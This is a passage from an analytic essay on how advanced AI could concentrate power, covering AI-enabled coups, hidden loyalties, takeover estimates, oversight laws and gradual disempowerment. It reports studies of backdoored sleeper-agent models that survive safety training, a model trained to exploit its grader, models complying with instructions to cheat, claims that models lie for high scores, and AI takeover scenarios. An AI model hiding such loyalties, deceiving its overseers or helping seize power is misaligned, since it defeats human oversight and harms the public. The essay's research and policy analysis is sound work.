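Computing power is more concentrated than the models are. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in large AI computing centres and China about 15 per cent. They estimated that companies owned about 80 per cent of the world's capacity, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Their data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, so these shares are uncertain. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may be only months behind the leading developers in quality but can run far fewer copies. In a contest between AI workforces, the number of copies could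 matter more than a lead of a few months in quality.

### Models that only some people may use

In 2026 governments and companies began to restrict access to the most capable models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took two new models offline in June, after the American government barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to supply one of them, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol. It called the restriction temporary and expected wider access within weeks.

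OpenAI, by contrast, planned to release its next model, Astra, broadly but to let only a limited group of testers use its full cyber abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). In November it offered another model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of customers in its Daybreak Red programme, which serves professionals who test systems by attacking them. The company said the model had found at least 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and produced attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*).

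These restrictions may not last long. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI planned to give the new model to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks, and that it gave them the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, immediately. OpenAI also reported more attempts to distil its models.

OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in the wider Daybreak programme, so use of the best AI is far from limited to a few people. But a handful of executives and officials can decide who gets a model and when, and the companies' own staff can use it before anyone else. Restrictions meant to prevent attacks can also weaken defenders. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that Daybreak's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

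### What would make a lead decisive

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one that would enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Forethought). The advantage has to be large enough to overpower all rivals together, so a lead over each of them separately may not be enough. Amadori and colleagues describe the dominance doctrine, in which the leader would use AI to develop new weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks that disabled its enemies' ability to retaliate. It could then force them to stop their own AI programmes, which would make its advantage permanent.

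Chan and colleagues make a more cautious version of this argument. Checks on power between countries, companies or branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. An intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. People with secret access to the best systems could also use them to persuade key decision-makers. But they also say that the spread of AI to others could help preserve checks on power, and that a lead in mainly defensive technology might even make the world more stable.

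The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical test. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It also had the world's largest economy. Yet the monopoly did not give it control over the Soviet Union, which in 1948 backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

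The Americans could not produce bombs quickly. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, they had only 13 in mid-1947, none of them assembled, and 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. Some prominent people, including John von Neumann, favoured attacking before the Soviet Union caught up, but the American government decided against it.

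The American nuclear monopoly also ended earlier than expected. In July 1949 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949. Soviet scientists had closely copied the American design, with help from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

AI could differ from nuclear weapons, partly because a company can copy a finished model in minutes, whereas each bomb needed scarce plutonium. Bostrom argued that human governments may leave a decisive advantage unused because of caution, moral objections or internal disagreement. A few people with obedient AI systems might have fewer restraints. Still, the American nuclear monopoly shows that even a four-year lead in a revolutionary weapon may not be decisive if the leader cannot produce enough of it in time.

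### Sabotage by rivals

A rival that expects to lose a race may attack before it is over. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat would deter any state from trying to dominate the others with AI, a situation they called mutual assured AI malfunction. Rivals could secretly damage such a state's training runs, launch open cyberattacks on its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them.

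A passage that Amadori and colleagues quote likens a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The conquest is an imperfect example of technological dominance, since Hernán Cortés fought alongside tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of his enemies. But the belief that a rival could become that powerful would be enough to provoke an attack, even if the belief were wrong.

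Deterrence depends on rivals seeing what is happening in time. Data centres are hard to hide, but a dangerous software improvement might happen inside an existing one, with no change visible from outside. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their newest systems internally first, so even their own government may not know how far they have automated research. A rival state might then attack too late, or attack a project that posed no threat.

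Sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. A delay of a few months could still matter a great deal if rivals were only a few months behind.

Even successful deterrence between countries would not protect people from a small group in their own country. For instance, China might stop the United States from dominating it without stopping an American faction from dominating other Americans.

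### Using a lead before it runs out

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI would change the world slowly. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals, armies and power companies have good reasons to be at least as slow with AI, since mistakes can kill people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports a similar objection from sceptics, that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

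Slow adoption hurts the leader more than its rivals, because they may catch up before the leader can use its advantage. A group that is six months ahead gains little from a new weapon if the factory to make it takes three years to build. Narayanan and Kapoor opposed limiting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because this would concentrate power.

Slow adoption gives much less protection against uses of AI that do not depend on anyone else adopting it. An AI company can use a better model for its own research the day it has one, and a cyberattack does not require the victim to change how it works. A lead of a few months could be long enough to carry out a cyberattack, but probably not to build an army of robots. Even after a successful cyberattack, a large country might still be able to fight back with soldiers and nuclear weapons.

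The dominance doctrine is therefore most plausible if AI research can keep accelerating without much more computing power, if copying does not speed up as well, and if the leader can act before its rivals catch up or attack. Critics need only one of these assumptions to be false. But if one is true, the others may be more likely to be true, because AI that made research much faster might also design factories that take less time to build and better weapons.

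Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software is improving, and how they divide computing power between running experiments and running AI researchers. They also suggest that governments develop ways to limit how quickly companies expand automated research. But they warn that a badly designed power to do this could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured.

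## Taking and keeping power without other people's cooperation

Today, even a group far ahead of its rivals would lose power if enough soldiers, officials and taxpayers refused to cooperate. The last of the five steps from forecasting to ruling is to stop needing their cooperation.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In a 1741 essay, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wondered why the few govern the many so easily when the many are always stronger. He concluded that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he mainly meant people's belief that the government is good for them and that it has a right to rule. He thought this was true of tyrants too. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to win over the soldiers he relied on to do it.

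A group can seize the capital and still fail if officials and workers refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, troops hostile to Germany's new republic occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, as chancellor. Senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days.

Selectorate theory deals with how many supporters a ruler needs and what it costs to keep them. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and their winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader cannot do without. Let S be the size of the selectorate, W the size of the coalition and R the money the ruler controls. In a stripped-down version of the theory, a rival who took over would pay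 R/W to each member of his own coalition, but a supporter who helped him would have only a W/S chance of a place in it. Changing sides is therefore worth

(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S

The ruler has to pay each of his W supporters slightly more than this, which takes a share W/S of his budget.

In selectorate theory, a dictator with $1 billion, a ruling party of 10,000 and an inner circle of 100 can keep the circle loyal for about $10 million. A leader who needs the support of half the electorate has to spend half the budget on keeping it, and schools and roads are a cheaper way to satisfy that many people than bribes. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone have challenged the statistical evidence for the theory, but its logic helps explain why AI matters here. If machines did the inner circle's work, the ruler would need almost no supporters and could keep almost all the money.

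In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that during a coup most officers want above all to avoid a civil war inside the army, so they try to join whichever side is going to win. Suppose an officer gains 1 from being on the winning side and loses 1 from being on the losing side. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining it is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and resisting it is worth 1 − 2p. He joins if p is above one half, whatever he thinks of the government. News that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 can therefore lead a whole army to join the coup, even though no unit has become stronger.

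In April 1967, a lieutenant with about 120 men captured the state radio station in Accra, Ghana, and came close to overthrowing the government. The result depended on what thousands of other soldiers, who had not joined him, believed about one another.

Hume, selectorate theory and Singh explain obedience differently, but in each account the ruler depends on people who could change sides. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the point to institutions in general, arguing that they have served people only because they needed people to take part.

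### How AI could replace cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. The paper considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The researchers accept that such AI is far beyond present systems, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to attempt a coup. They identify three conditions that would make one more likely: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

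An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one leader instead of laws or institutions. Such a workforce removes the check that people provide when they refuse orders. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have the lawmakers dragged out. The troops did not do it, and within three hours of the declaration the lawmakers had voted to end martial law. Robots built to put the president's orders first would presumably have removed the lawmakers.

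Armies will probably be cautious about replacing soldiers with machines, but Davidson and colleagues expect competition with other countries to make them move faster. A coup would not require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. AI could also do the work of strikers, so a general strike like the one that defeated the Kapp Putsch in Germany in 1920 might fail. The new ruler could eventually use AI to replace even the allies who had helped him.

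A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Inspection no longer works as a check, because the army or ministry using the system believes it follows the law. A secret loyalty also reduces the risk from informers. If a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. A chief executive who could give the same work to obedient AI systems would have to trust hardly anyone. Davidson and colleagues therefore worry most about the leaders of AI companies, who might have each generation of AI pass a hidden loyalty on to the next until the armed forces were using systems that had it.

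Opponents can check a group when they are about as well informed and well equipped as it is. Exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI systems, removes that check. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company could carry out about 10^23 calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so if an AI system were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of it. A president with such a workforce might get better legal and political advice than the courts, the legislature and the opposition put together, and would need that advantage only until he had taken power.

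These conditions reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access could get advice on which systems to put in the army, and a company with a large technical lead could hide a loyalty that government inspectors could not find.

### Whether a model can hide a loyalty

Researchers have trained AI models to behave well in tests and badly when they see a particular signal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe computer code if the request gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. When the team trained the models to behave safely on requests designed to provoke misbehaviour, some learned to recognise the real signal more precisely, and so looked safer than they were.

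A few months later, Anthropic researchers found that a simple measurement of activity inside these models showed quite reliably when one was about to misbehave. But they had planted the behaviour themselves, and a loyalty designed to escape such measurements might be much harder to find.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested a full audit by training a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, and asking four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could study the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only use the finished model. A government inspector with only that access may therefore miss problems that one with fuller access would catch.

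A model can also favour its owner, apparently without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about subjects such as immigration. xAI said the model had tried to work out what its maker might think, and changed the model's instructions. Users could see the searches, so this was not a secret loyalty, and looking up Musk's opinions is very different from helping him seize a state. Nobody has shown that a model can secretly pursue a complicated plan on someone's behalf for months while people use and test it every day.

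### How likely a takeover is

On 26 November 2026, the LessWrong user nonplus published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which gives estimates for each of the main ways a small group could take control. It also appeared in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. Nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

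Most of the 23 per cent comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler has already dealt with opposition at home, so his main obstacle is presumably other countries. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Together they have legal authority, an army and the AI, but they would still have to get past courts, legislators and their own staff.

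Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent. According to nonplus, the main obstacle is the government of the company's home country, which can notice the company's growing power and is strong enough to step in. Other researchers might rank the routes differently. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours guide, Rose Hadshar describes disagreement about whether company leaders or heads of state are the greater danger, and whether to worry more about deliberate seizures of power or economic forces.

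The estimates combine nonplus's gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, about smaller questions. Dividing a route into steps makes the assumptions easier to criticise, but small errors multiply. If a route needs four steps and each has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the route has a 6 per cent chance. At 60 per cent a step, the route's chance is 13 per cent, and at 40 per cent it is less than 3 per cent. Hardly anyone could say with confidence which of these is right for something that has never happened, and nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide.

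The 23 per cent also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved. A reader might give the first an 80 per cent chance, and the second a 50 per cent chance if the first happens. The chance of reaching rule by fewer than 25 people in this way is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9 per cent.

Some critics distrust all such numbers. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers with long experience of environmental debates, who claim no special knowledge of AI, argue that people should look closely at the routes and assumptions behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophe. By that standard, nonplus does better than people who give a single number with no explanation, because nonplus separates the routes and names the obstacles to each. But the estimates are more useful for comparing routes than for judging the size of the risk.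 The argument that a head of government starts with more power than a chief executive is fairly strong, and it would hold whether the true total were 5 per cent or 40.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by late 2030, and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. On average, they gave the centralisation of power more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if governments and companies took practical steps against it.

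Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. If a few companies overcharged their customers by $100 billion, that could therefore count as catastrophic even if the companies ruled no one. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody took extra precautions, and none less than 5 per cent, so a high figure for concentrated power would not distinguish it from most of the other risks. Their answers show that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond Forethought, but they cannot confirm an estimate about 25 people and superintelligence.

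### Whether governments could stop a company

Governments have broken powerful companies before, though not always quickly. In a Bloomberg column published in Bulgarian by Investor.bg as *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, Gautam Mukunda gives the example of the British East India Company, which collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Its soldiers swore loyalty to the company, not the Crown. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money. Britain took over its territory and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857, more than ninety years after the company won the right to tax Bengal.

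AI companies are in a much weaker position today. They have no armies, and 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns even 1 per cent of world output. When the American government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company complied.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that this could change if AI research sped up enough to turn a few months' lead into an enormous difference in ability. The police and the army might then need the leading company's AI to protect them from attacks that only the same AI could carry out. If that AI put the company's orders first, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best systems and use them to develop weapons. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that a privately built AI able to match people at most intellectual work would by default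 answer to the company's chief executive, or to the company's own governance rules.

A government that foresaw a company overpowering it might take over the company first. A reader who replied to Cotra thinks that partial or full nationalisation is more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that it would give the president and his officials great influence over what the models are trained to do. Nationalisation could therefore make the head of government more dangerous, and nonplus already thinks most of the risk comes from the head of government.

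### Refusal, resistance and loss of control

AI systems might themselves refuse to help a small group take or keep power. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped past seizures of power, and tells Claude to refuse such help even if Anthropic asks for it. A model that reliably refused would restore some of the protection lost when machines replace soldiers and officials, and it might do so better than a frightened conscript would.

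Some evidence suggests that AI models refuse wrongful instructions less readily than people do. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models complied much more often than human helpers when openly told to cheat in games played for small sums. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but did not always stop it. These results may not carry over to a coup, because the models tested are now old and helping with a coup is far more obviously wrong than misreporting a die roll. A bigger problem with relying on models to refuse is that whoever controls a model's training can train it to comply and then make many copies of it, whereas human soldiers are harder to change and cannot be copied.

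The public and the opposition could act before machines replaced the army. The replacement would take years and large budgets, and meanwhile legislators could refuse the money and officers could object. But each step might look reasonable, for instance because recruits were scarce or a rival country was automating faster. Davidson and colleagues also think it most plausible that the person who finally takes power starts out wanting much less, so opponents may have no plot to discover. Foreign governments could threaten sanctions or sabotage, but they would have less reason to if the new ruler left them alone.

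A ruler with robot soldiers would still need electricity, spare parts and chips. At first, he would also depend on the engineers who maintained the machines, just as Hume's sultan depended on his guards, but there might be few enough engineers to watch or bribe. His need for chips is a better safeguard, because some of the equipment used to make them comes from countries he does not control. Both limits on his power would last only until AI could do the engineers' work and the country could produce its own supplies.

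A group might also lose control of the AI it had used. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents a series of lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's AI testing centre who is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano believes that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will cheat or lie to get them, and that penalties sometimes only teach them to cheat more cleverly. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted almost as they would have in an attempted takeover, but their goals were too limited for them to complete one.

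The two writers in the Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that those agents acted of their own volition. But a ruler could worry about machines ignoring instructions without believing that they have volition. Some plotters would give up if they thought Christiano might be right.

The risk of misaligned AI may not deter people who want power badly enough. They may persuade themselves that their own systems are safe, especially if the systems behave well until the coup is over. Davidson and colleagues think a coup that relied on misaligned AI could succeed for a while before the AI took power from the plotters. The 23 per cent estimate excludes this possibility because it assumes researchers have solved the alignment problem. Solving it would remove the danger of AI disobeying its users, but it would also make AI a more dependable tool for a small group.

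### Rules, audits and shared access

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to forbid their models to help with coups in their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Anthropic's constitution already forbids this. A late 2025 version of OpenAI's specification also rules out using its models to undermine human autonomy or people's participation in civic life. Companies can rewrite these public promises, although openly breaking them would be embarrassing.

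Davidson and colleagues also want such rules in the contracts under which companies sell AI to governments, because a contract can't be changed unless both sides agree. According to Investor.bg, the American defence department clashed with Anthropic because the company would not let its models power fully autonomous weapons. A supplier can therefore refuse a government's demands, though the government can look for a more willing supplier.

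Rules also do nothing against a deliberately hidden loyalty, so Davidson and colleagues want independent teams to examine the models, their training data and the code used to train them. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that this access makes a large difference. The auditors would also need protection from the company's senior executives, who are among the people most able to plant a loyalty. An audit checks only one version of a model, so auditors would have to repeat it whenever the company trained a new one.

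Another proposal is to give several branches of government access to the best AI. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this was among the measures she found most promising. A parliamentary committee with a model as good as the president's could check his lawyers' arguments or notice that a new security programme gave him unusual powers. The committee would still need the right to see the documents, and good advice cannot stop military force. Davidson and colleagues therefore add that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

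Cotra would require companies to sell any model that they use internally. Outsiders would then have the same systems at the same time, but those outsiders would include criminals and hostile governments. In 2026 the American government and the companies instead limited the most capable models to approved customers. Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. An outside body would have to verify compliance with both rules. Law-abiding models would be a good check on a chief executive, but they would be less effective against a president whose allies could change the law.

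The most notable statement from inside a leading company came in August 2026, in Dean Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). Ball had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy and had joined OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026), but he wrote for himself and not for the company. He took his theme from James Madison, a main designer of the American constitution, who doubted that "parchment barriers" could hold back people who wanted power. Madison's remedy was to give other officials both the means and a motive to resist such people.

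Dean Ball argues that political power has always depended on the labour and consent of many people, and that robots and automated offices may end this. People could go on voting and still lose their influence. He opposes spreading power as widely as possible, because a world in which anyone could easily harm millions would be just as badly balanced. He wants dangerous actions by AI systems to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, while letting people use AI anonymously in many settings. He admits that his principles conflict. The essay also leaves open who would enforce them, which is a large omission given its theme, though Ball presents the essay as the start of a research programme.

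Ball also quotes Hume, adding the word "popular" before "opinion". The added word suits a democracy, but Hume's sultan had already lost popular support and depended only on his guards. With an automated army, such a ruler would no longer need his guards' support either.

### Agreements and laws

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports that the signatories called it "morally binding". The accord recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone, so the accord is not legally binding. Görgen is a severe critic of the companies, but a defender of the accord would still have to explain what happens to a company that ignores it.

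A board can in principle dismiss a chief executive who misuses the company's AI. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, for other reasons, but he returned within five days after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Their threat decided the matter because the company could not run without them. If AI did most of their work, threatening to leave would give staff less influence, whether they supported the chief executive or opposed him.

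Some American states have passed laws that do bind the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. Developers have to cover risks from models they use only internally, which could give officials some warning of exclusive access. They also have to describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

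Neither state wrote its law with coups in mind. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving something such as a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. If a chief executive secretly made a model loyal to himself, that might not meet this definition until somebody used the model to do great harm. A fine of $1 million would also do little to deter a company worth hundreds of billions. The protection for employees may be more useful, as long as the company still has employees who know what it is doing. Both laws could also stop applying, since the Trump administration has tried to override state regulation of AI.

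Nearly all of these checks apply to companies, while nonplus attributes most of the risk to heads of government. Constitutions, courts and criminal laws do bind a president, because officials and soldiers carry out the courts' decisions. An automated civil service would need an obligation to carry out those decisions built into it before a president could order that obligation removed.

National oversight of AI is small so far. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. Britain hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign an agreement on AI at a summit in November 2027. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, writing in September that the only control AI needs is a strong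 and smart president.

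## How people could lose influence without anyone seizing power

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how most people could lose their influence through many ordinary decisions to use AI in place of a person. A bank might replace its loan officers, a ministry might replace its clerks, and readers might come to prefer an AI's stories to a novelist's. Each decision may be sensible, and nobody has to want the overall result. Rules against coups would not prevent this loss of influence, because it can happen without a coup.

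People influence economies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without trying, because both have needed human work, which has been a reason to keep people alive, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever been able to manage without people.

### Why economies, states and cultures have served people

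Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and payment for work has made up about 60 per cent for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Companies grow, ship and sell coffee because millions of people earn enough to buy it. If AI did most of the work, more of the money would go to the AI's owners, and producers would cater to them instead.

Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI even if their managers have doubts. A firm in which a person approves every order may lose customers to one that lets AI decide in a second. Students may avoid training for work that AI seems likely to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people and gives employers another reason to automate.

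Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they depended on their subjects for taxes and military service. They also mention that authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and that both places became democracies about two generations later. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours.

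A less familiar argument concerns culture. Beliefs and customs compete for followers, and until now only people could follow them or pass them on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have almost none today. If AI systems produced and circulated most writing and conversation, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without healthy believers to pass it on.

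### Why one system may not rescue another

People might vote for a government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could still lose influence, because they would depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Duvenaud expects that many citizens would become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government to give them more would be their only way to get ahead.

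Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and get laws that let them replace more people. A state that regulated AI-made culture to protect its citizens would gain some influence over what they read about the state.

This could also work in people's favour, since they now have money, votes and cultural influence, and could use each to defend the others. The argument therefore needs a reason why the decline would begin. The easiest one to measure is a fall in the share of income that goes to workers.

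### Labour's share of income

Suppose that output, Y, depends on capital, K, which includes machines and AI, and on labour, L:

Y = (K^r + L^r)^(1/r)

Here r measures how easily capital replaces labour. If capital and labour each earn what an extra unit of them adds to output, labour's share of income is

L^r/(K^r + L^r)

With one unit each of labour and capital, labour's share is half, whatever r is. If capital grows to 100 units, labour's share depends on r. If r is 0.5, capital replaces labour easily, and labour's share falls to 1/(10 + 1), or about 9 per cent. If r is −1, capital is a poor replacement, as when a bakery has a hundred ovens but only one baker to run them, and labour's share rises to 1/(0.01 + 1), or about 99 per cent.

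Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. When r is 0.5, output rises from 4 to 121 and total wages rise from 2 to 11, so workers become more than five times richer while their share falls from 50% to about 9%. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment", because people grow richer but direct less and less of the economy. They use "absolute disempowerment" for when people cannot afford necessities, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. When r is −1, wages rise only about fourfold and output only doubles, because the shortage of labour limits growth.

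Economists usually express r as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If the elasticity is above 1, labour's share of income falls as capital grows. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives the same threshold for AI, but in its model more AI lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3.

American workers' share is falling. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives the official figure for the second quarter of 2026 as 52.8 per cent, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and the lowest since records began in 1947. The index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell by another 0.7 per cent in the third quarter. The stable 60 per cent in Kulveit and colleagues' paper therefore looks out of date, at least on this measure.

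Most of the fall in US workers' share of GDP came too early for current AI to have caused it. McGeever (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low*, notes that the fall accelerated around 2000. Haver Analytics, which adjusts the figures for certain taxes, finds that the share fell from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022. It also finds that the further fall many people expect from AI has not happened yet.

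Albrecht writes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below 1. If those estimates are right, building more machines should have raised labour's share of income, so something else, such as cheap imports or the market power of large companies, probably explains why that share fell. Albrecht also discusses an argument by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that AI will make capital a much better substitute for labour than before.

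Evidence from workplaces is mixed. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported that an AI assistant made customer-service agents about 15 per cent more productive, with the largest gains among the least experienced. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes that AI may complement labour in some occupations by helping less-skilled workers. But an assistant that helps beginners now could replace them once it can handle whole calls.

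New kinds of work could also make up for lost ones, as they have before. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40 per cent if no new human tasks appear and about 60 per cent if they fully balance automation. These are model results, not forecasts. For past machines, r was probably below zero, but economists have no good direct estimate for AI, especially AI that could do nearly every job. Even rising wages would not rule out a later collapse. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do the last tasks.

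### The comparison with oil states

A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might come to resemble a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a source such as oil and needs little from its citizens. Political scientists have studied rentier states for decades, so this part of the argument is easier to test than the rest.

In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. He suggested that low taxes weaken the demand for representation, and that oil money pays for favours and police. Laura Paler later tested the point about taxes with nearly 1,900 people in an Indonesian district. She led some to think of the local budget as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Those who thought of it as their taxes were more willing to monitor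 the government.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that many oil states were dictatorships before they found oil. They compared countries with their own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy, but only from the 1970s, when governments took over the profits that foreign companies had collected.

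If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the money. The profits from AI now go mainly to companies and their investors. The comparison with oil would fit best if a government owned the leading AI systems or depended on taxes from a few firms. Norway suggests that a country that is already a stable democracy when the money arrives can remain one.

Saudis live fairly comfortably but have little political say, since they cannot vote in national elections. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments provide free schools and health care. Comparing a highly automated state to an oil state may understate how much influence people could lose, because an oil state still needs soldiers, teachers and engineers, and a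 highly automated state would need far fewer of them.

### Safer but with less say

A person has agency over something if she knows her options and can choose among them, and if her choice affects the outcome. Better protection does not guarantee any of these conditions.

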